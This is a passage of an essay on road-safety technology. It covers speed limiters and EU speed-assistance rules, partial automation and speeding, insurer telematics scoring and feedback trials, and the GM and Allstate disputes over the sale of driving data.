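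The drivers had not necessarily been practising the action that would make keeping to the limit a habit, though four months seems long enough to form one, given how often people drive. A driver with that habit would ease off the accelerator on seeing a 30 mph sign. With the system on, she could keep her foot down and the engine would not respond, so the car was doing what the habit would have had to take over. Lai and colleagues observed people relying on this cut-off rather than on the speedometer.

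The researchers attribute this to a difference in rewards. The benefit of keeping to the limit is mostly avoided crashes, which drivers don't notice, whereas speeding is enjoyable immediately. Drivers became less convinced that speeding would get them there sooner, which was accurate, but more convinced that it would make them feel good. They also came to see overriding the system as less morally wrong, perhaps because they had done it so often.

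Speed cameras can produce a similar pattern over a few hundred metres. *Smartphone-Based Method for Automated Speed Enforcement* (2026) reports that speeding fell by an average of 73% at fixed camera sites in New York's school zones. It also describes a "kangaroo effect", in which drivers slow down for a camera and speed up after passing it.

In the British trial, carry-over, the share of a change that outlasts the system, was about 0.1 on 30 mph roads and −0.25 on 70 mph roads. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. That would be a serious failing in an app sold as a way to build habits. It matters less here because drivers owe pedestrians safe driving, and it makes no difference to a pedestrian why a car is slow. A driver can also keep relying on a limiter for as long as she drives, much as she relies on her glasses.

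Dependence on the system becomes a problem when a driver switches it off or drives a car without it. Voluntary use fits poorly with the argument from duties to others, because it leaves out many of the drivers who put others at risk. Of the people in the trial, 54% would have had the system in their own car if its use were voluntary, but 62% approved of requiring it in all new cars and 56% approved of making everyone use it. Some may have been willing to accept a limit only if other drivers had to accept it too.

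### Speed assistance in new European cars

The European Union has required speed assistance in new types of car since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. A warning is enough to comply, as Reagan and Cicchino explain, but a manufacturer may instead fit a pedal that resists or a limiter that the driver can override. The driver can turn the system off for a trip, but it comes back on when she next starts the car, so she has to decide each time whether to use it. The rule therefore gives other people little guarantee that she will keep to the speed limit.

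Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of speed assistance on crashes yet. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), many other safety systems have also been compulsory in new cars since 2024, so a fall in crashes among these cars would not show which system caused it. Reagan and Cicchino cite an estimate that wide use of speed assistance could cut crashes by 30%. A beep is unlikely to achieve as much, particularly if drivers silence it at the start of each trip.

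New cars are also replacing old ones slowly. ETSC (2026) cites the EU's auditors, who expect the vehicle safety rules to save fewer lives than planned because Europeans are keeping their cars for longer. Approval tests may also miss faults. Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, tested speed assistance on real roads and found gaps in how regulators evaluate it.

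The European Commission plans to evaluate the rules in 2027 (ETSC, 2026). In July 2026, *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026) repeated a still unconfirmed Daily Mail report that the Commission wants cars to slow down automatically, perhaps from 2030. Such a rule would resemble the British system if drivers could override it, but without an override, the problems with overtaking and wrong speed limits would need to be solved first.

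### Fleets and offenders

American programmes have focused on narrower groups. New York City began fitting limiters to some of its own vehicles in 2022, and a federal evaluation found that the time drivers spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by about 64%. An employer that owns the cars and is liable for the damage they cause has a good claim to limit their speed. The drivers' agreement counts for less than a private motorist's would, because they could lose their jobs for refusing, but the limit applies only when they drive the city's vehicles.

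A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts order speed limiters for some dangerous drivers, including people convicted of reckless driving at over 100 mph. Washington State plans to start a similar scheme in 2029. It is too early to know whether offenders in these schemes will drive more safely once the limiter is removed. The British results give little reason to expect that they will, so courts should probably count on a limiter to protect people only while it is fitted.

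Orders of this kind are easier to justify than a hard limit for everyone. Signs and fines have already failed to stop the offender, and the usual alternative, suspending her licence, restricts her much more than a limiter, which still lets her drive to work. In the British trial, 87% of the drivers who opposed compulsory speed assistance for everyone approved of it for speeding offenders.

For everyone else, a designer can trade some safety for acceptance by letting drivers go slightly over the limit. Only a quarter to a third of the Americans whom Reagan and Cicchino surveyed would accept a system that stepped in at 1 to 2 mph over, but most would accept one that waited until 10 mph over. That might be reasonable on a 70 mph motorway, but such a system would not have stepped in to slow the car that hit the man in the crossing example above, which was going only 5 mph over the limit.

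### Regular driving that is too fast

Some driving aids make a car's movements more regular without slowing it down. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front, while the driver remains responsible. In *The Impact of Electrification and Partial Automation on Driver Speeding Behavior*, Gershon, Noonan and Lenneman (2025) followed 24 drivers for a month each, over about 38,000 miles in total. Half drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot, and half drove a Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise.

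With partial automation, cars on motorways and similar roads spent more of their time cruising, with hardly any acceleration or braking, so other drivers could have predicted their speed better. But spells of speeding lasted 2.9 times as long as they did without automation, and drivers exceeded the limit by about 1.3 times as much.

This is probably because someone driving by hand drifts above the limit and back, whereas someone who sets the system to 75 mph in a 70 zone stays at 75 until traffic gets in the way. Telematics Wire's *IIHS study finds drivers significantly more likely to speed* describes an earlier American study that fits this account. Drivers were speeding 95% of the time with adaptive cruise control (which holds a chosen speed and distance) or partial automation, compared with 77% when driving by hand, and many deliberately chose a speed over the limit.

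Neither result proves that automation makes people speed. Drivers decide when to turn it on, and they may do so mostly on clear roads, where they would have driven fast anyway. Two car models are also a small sample. But the figures are enough to show that driving can be regular without being safe, like the behaviour of the patient who regularly skips her pills. Steady driving helps other people only if they can cope with the speed.

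Drivers like the aids that make driving comfortable. In a survey by European motoring clubs, FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026), 69% of drivers used adaptive cruise control frequently or always, and only 12.8% switched it off. Nearly a third did not use lane keeping, which steers a drifting car back towards its lane, and another third turned it off, with many finding it less reliable. Drivers' approval is therefore an unsafe guide to what protects other people, because adaptive cruise control may help drivers speed, while lane keeping could stop them hitting a cyclist.

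### What an insurer wants from a safe driver

Car insurers also try to change how people drive. Many offer a discount to customers who let an app or a device in the car score their driving, typically from speed, hard braking, phone use, mileage and time of day. Suppose a customer's claims cost the insurer an average of €700 a year. If the score leads her to drive more safely and that cost falls to €600, the insurer saves €100, she may get a discount, and the people around her are safer.

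But an insurer can also profit without making anyone safer. It can use scores to find drivers who were already careful, win them from its rivals with a discount, and charge the rest more. Prices may then reflect risk better, while the number of crashes stays the same.

A driving score built to predict insurance claims also penalises behaviour that breaches no duty to other people. A nurse who drives home at two in the morning may score worse than a colleague on the day shift, even though both keep to the speed limit. She could raise her score by giving up night work, but that would benefit the insurer more than it would protect pedestrians. Hard braking is a useful sign that someone follows too closely, but it is also the right response to a child running into the road. A designer who cared mainly about other road users would give more weight to speed near schools and less to when or how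 much people drive.

Drivers' duties to other people can justify an insurer's app pressing them to slow down, but not every nudge it gives. If the app discourages night driving because claims are higher then, it needs the customer's approval, as any other app would.

### After the feedback ends

*Evaluating the Long-Term Effects of Telematics Driver Feedback on Speeding Behavior* (Kontaxi and Yannis, 2025) examines what happens when an app stops giving drivers feedback. A 21-month experiment in Greece first recorded drivers without giving them feedback, then added several kinds of feedback in stages, and finally withdrew it all. The analysis covers 31 car drivers who took part in every phase and made 24,904 trips.

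Speeding, phone use and hard braking decreased while drivers received feedback and partly rebounded after it stopped. Using survival analysis, the researchers estimated that 82.3% of drivers had not returned to their earlier level of speeding after 50 trips without feedback, 65.2% after 100 and 46.8% after 150.

This is more carry-over than in the British trial, at least for a while, possibly because the drivers themselves had to slow down in response to the feedback. The comparison is rough, though, because the Greek drivers were not randomly assigned to get feedback, and those who stayed for every phase may have been unusually keen. The experiment also ran from July 2019 to March 2021, and emptier roads during the pandemic may have encouraged some of them to speed.

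In 2024, Jeffrey Ebert, Kit Delgado and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a randomised trial that gives better evidence about what remains after rewards stop. They recruited 1,653 customers of the American insurer Progressive who already let its app score their driving and who handled their phones for at least two minutes per hour at the wheel. A control group got only information about the risks. The other groups also got a phone mount, and some of them made a commitment and got tips on driving without touching the phone. Two of these groups also had weekly goals and competed with other drivers, and one of the two could win money.

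Over ten weeks, the group with the competition handled their phones 20.5% less than the control group, and the group that could also win money handled them 27.6% less. Both groups appeared to keep up nearly all of the reduction for the 25 to 65 days that the researchers continued to follow them.

The insurer was still recording these customers' driving to set their premiums, so the trial removed the game and the prizes but not the scoring. The drivers also kept their phone mounts, which make it easier to leave a phone alone. The result is good evidence that a company doesn't have to keep paying people forever to stay off their phones. It doesn't show whether the drivers would have stayed off them after leaving the insurer, when their driving was no longer being recorded. The trial was also about phone use, which drivers may find easier to give up than the pleasure of going fast.

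### The sale of driving data

Driving records are valuable to companies the driver has never dealt with. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, accused General Motors of collecting and selling data on drivers' location and behaviour without their informed consent. The company had promoted one of the features involved, Smart Driver, as a way for people to assess their own driving. According to the agency, the data went to consumer reporting firms, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse cover. An order that became final in January 2026 bars General Motors from giving such data to those firms for five years.

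Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity in January 2025. The state alleges that they paid the makers of unrelated phone apps to include software that tracked people's movements, and used the data to judge them as drivers. Such software can't reliably determine whether the phone's owner was driving or riding in a taxi.

In both cases, the claim that better driving protects other people is irrelevant, because a score gives a customer no reason to slow down if she doesn't know about it, so pedestrians gain nothing. The Smart Driver feature would also have failed the test of bearable disclosure for many users, who might have declined a tool for improving their driving if the company had plainly told them it could raise their premiums.

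These disputes may make drivers warier of systems that do protect others. *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2025) surveyed 286 Californian drivers. Most recognised that speed assistance could improve safety, but many worried about losing control of the car, unreliable technology and the privacy of their data. The privacy worry is the easiest to remove, because the system needs only the car's position, its speed and the current limit, and can delete all three a moment later.
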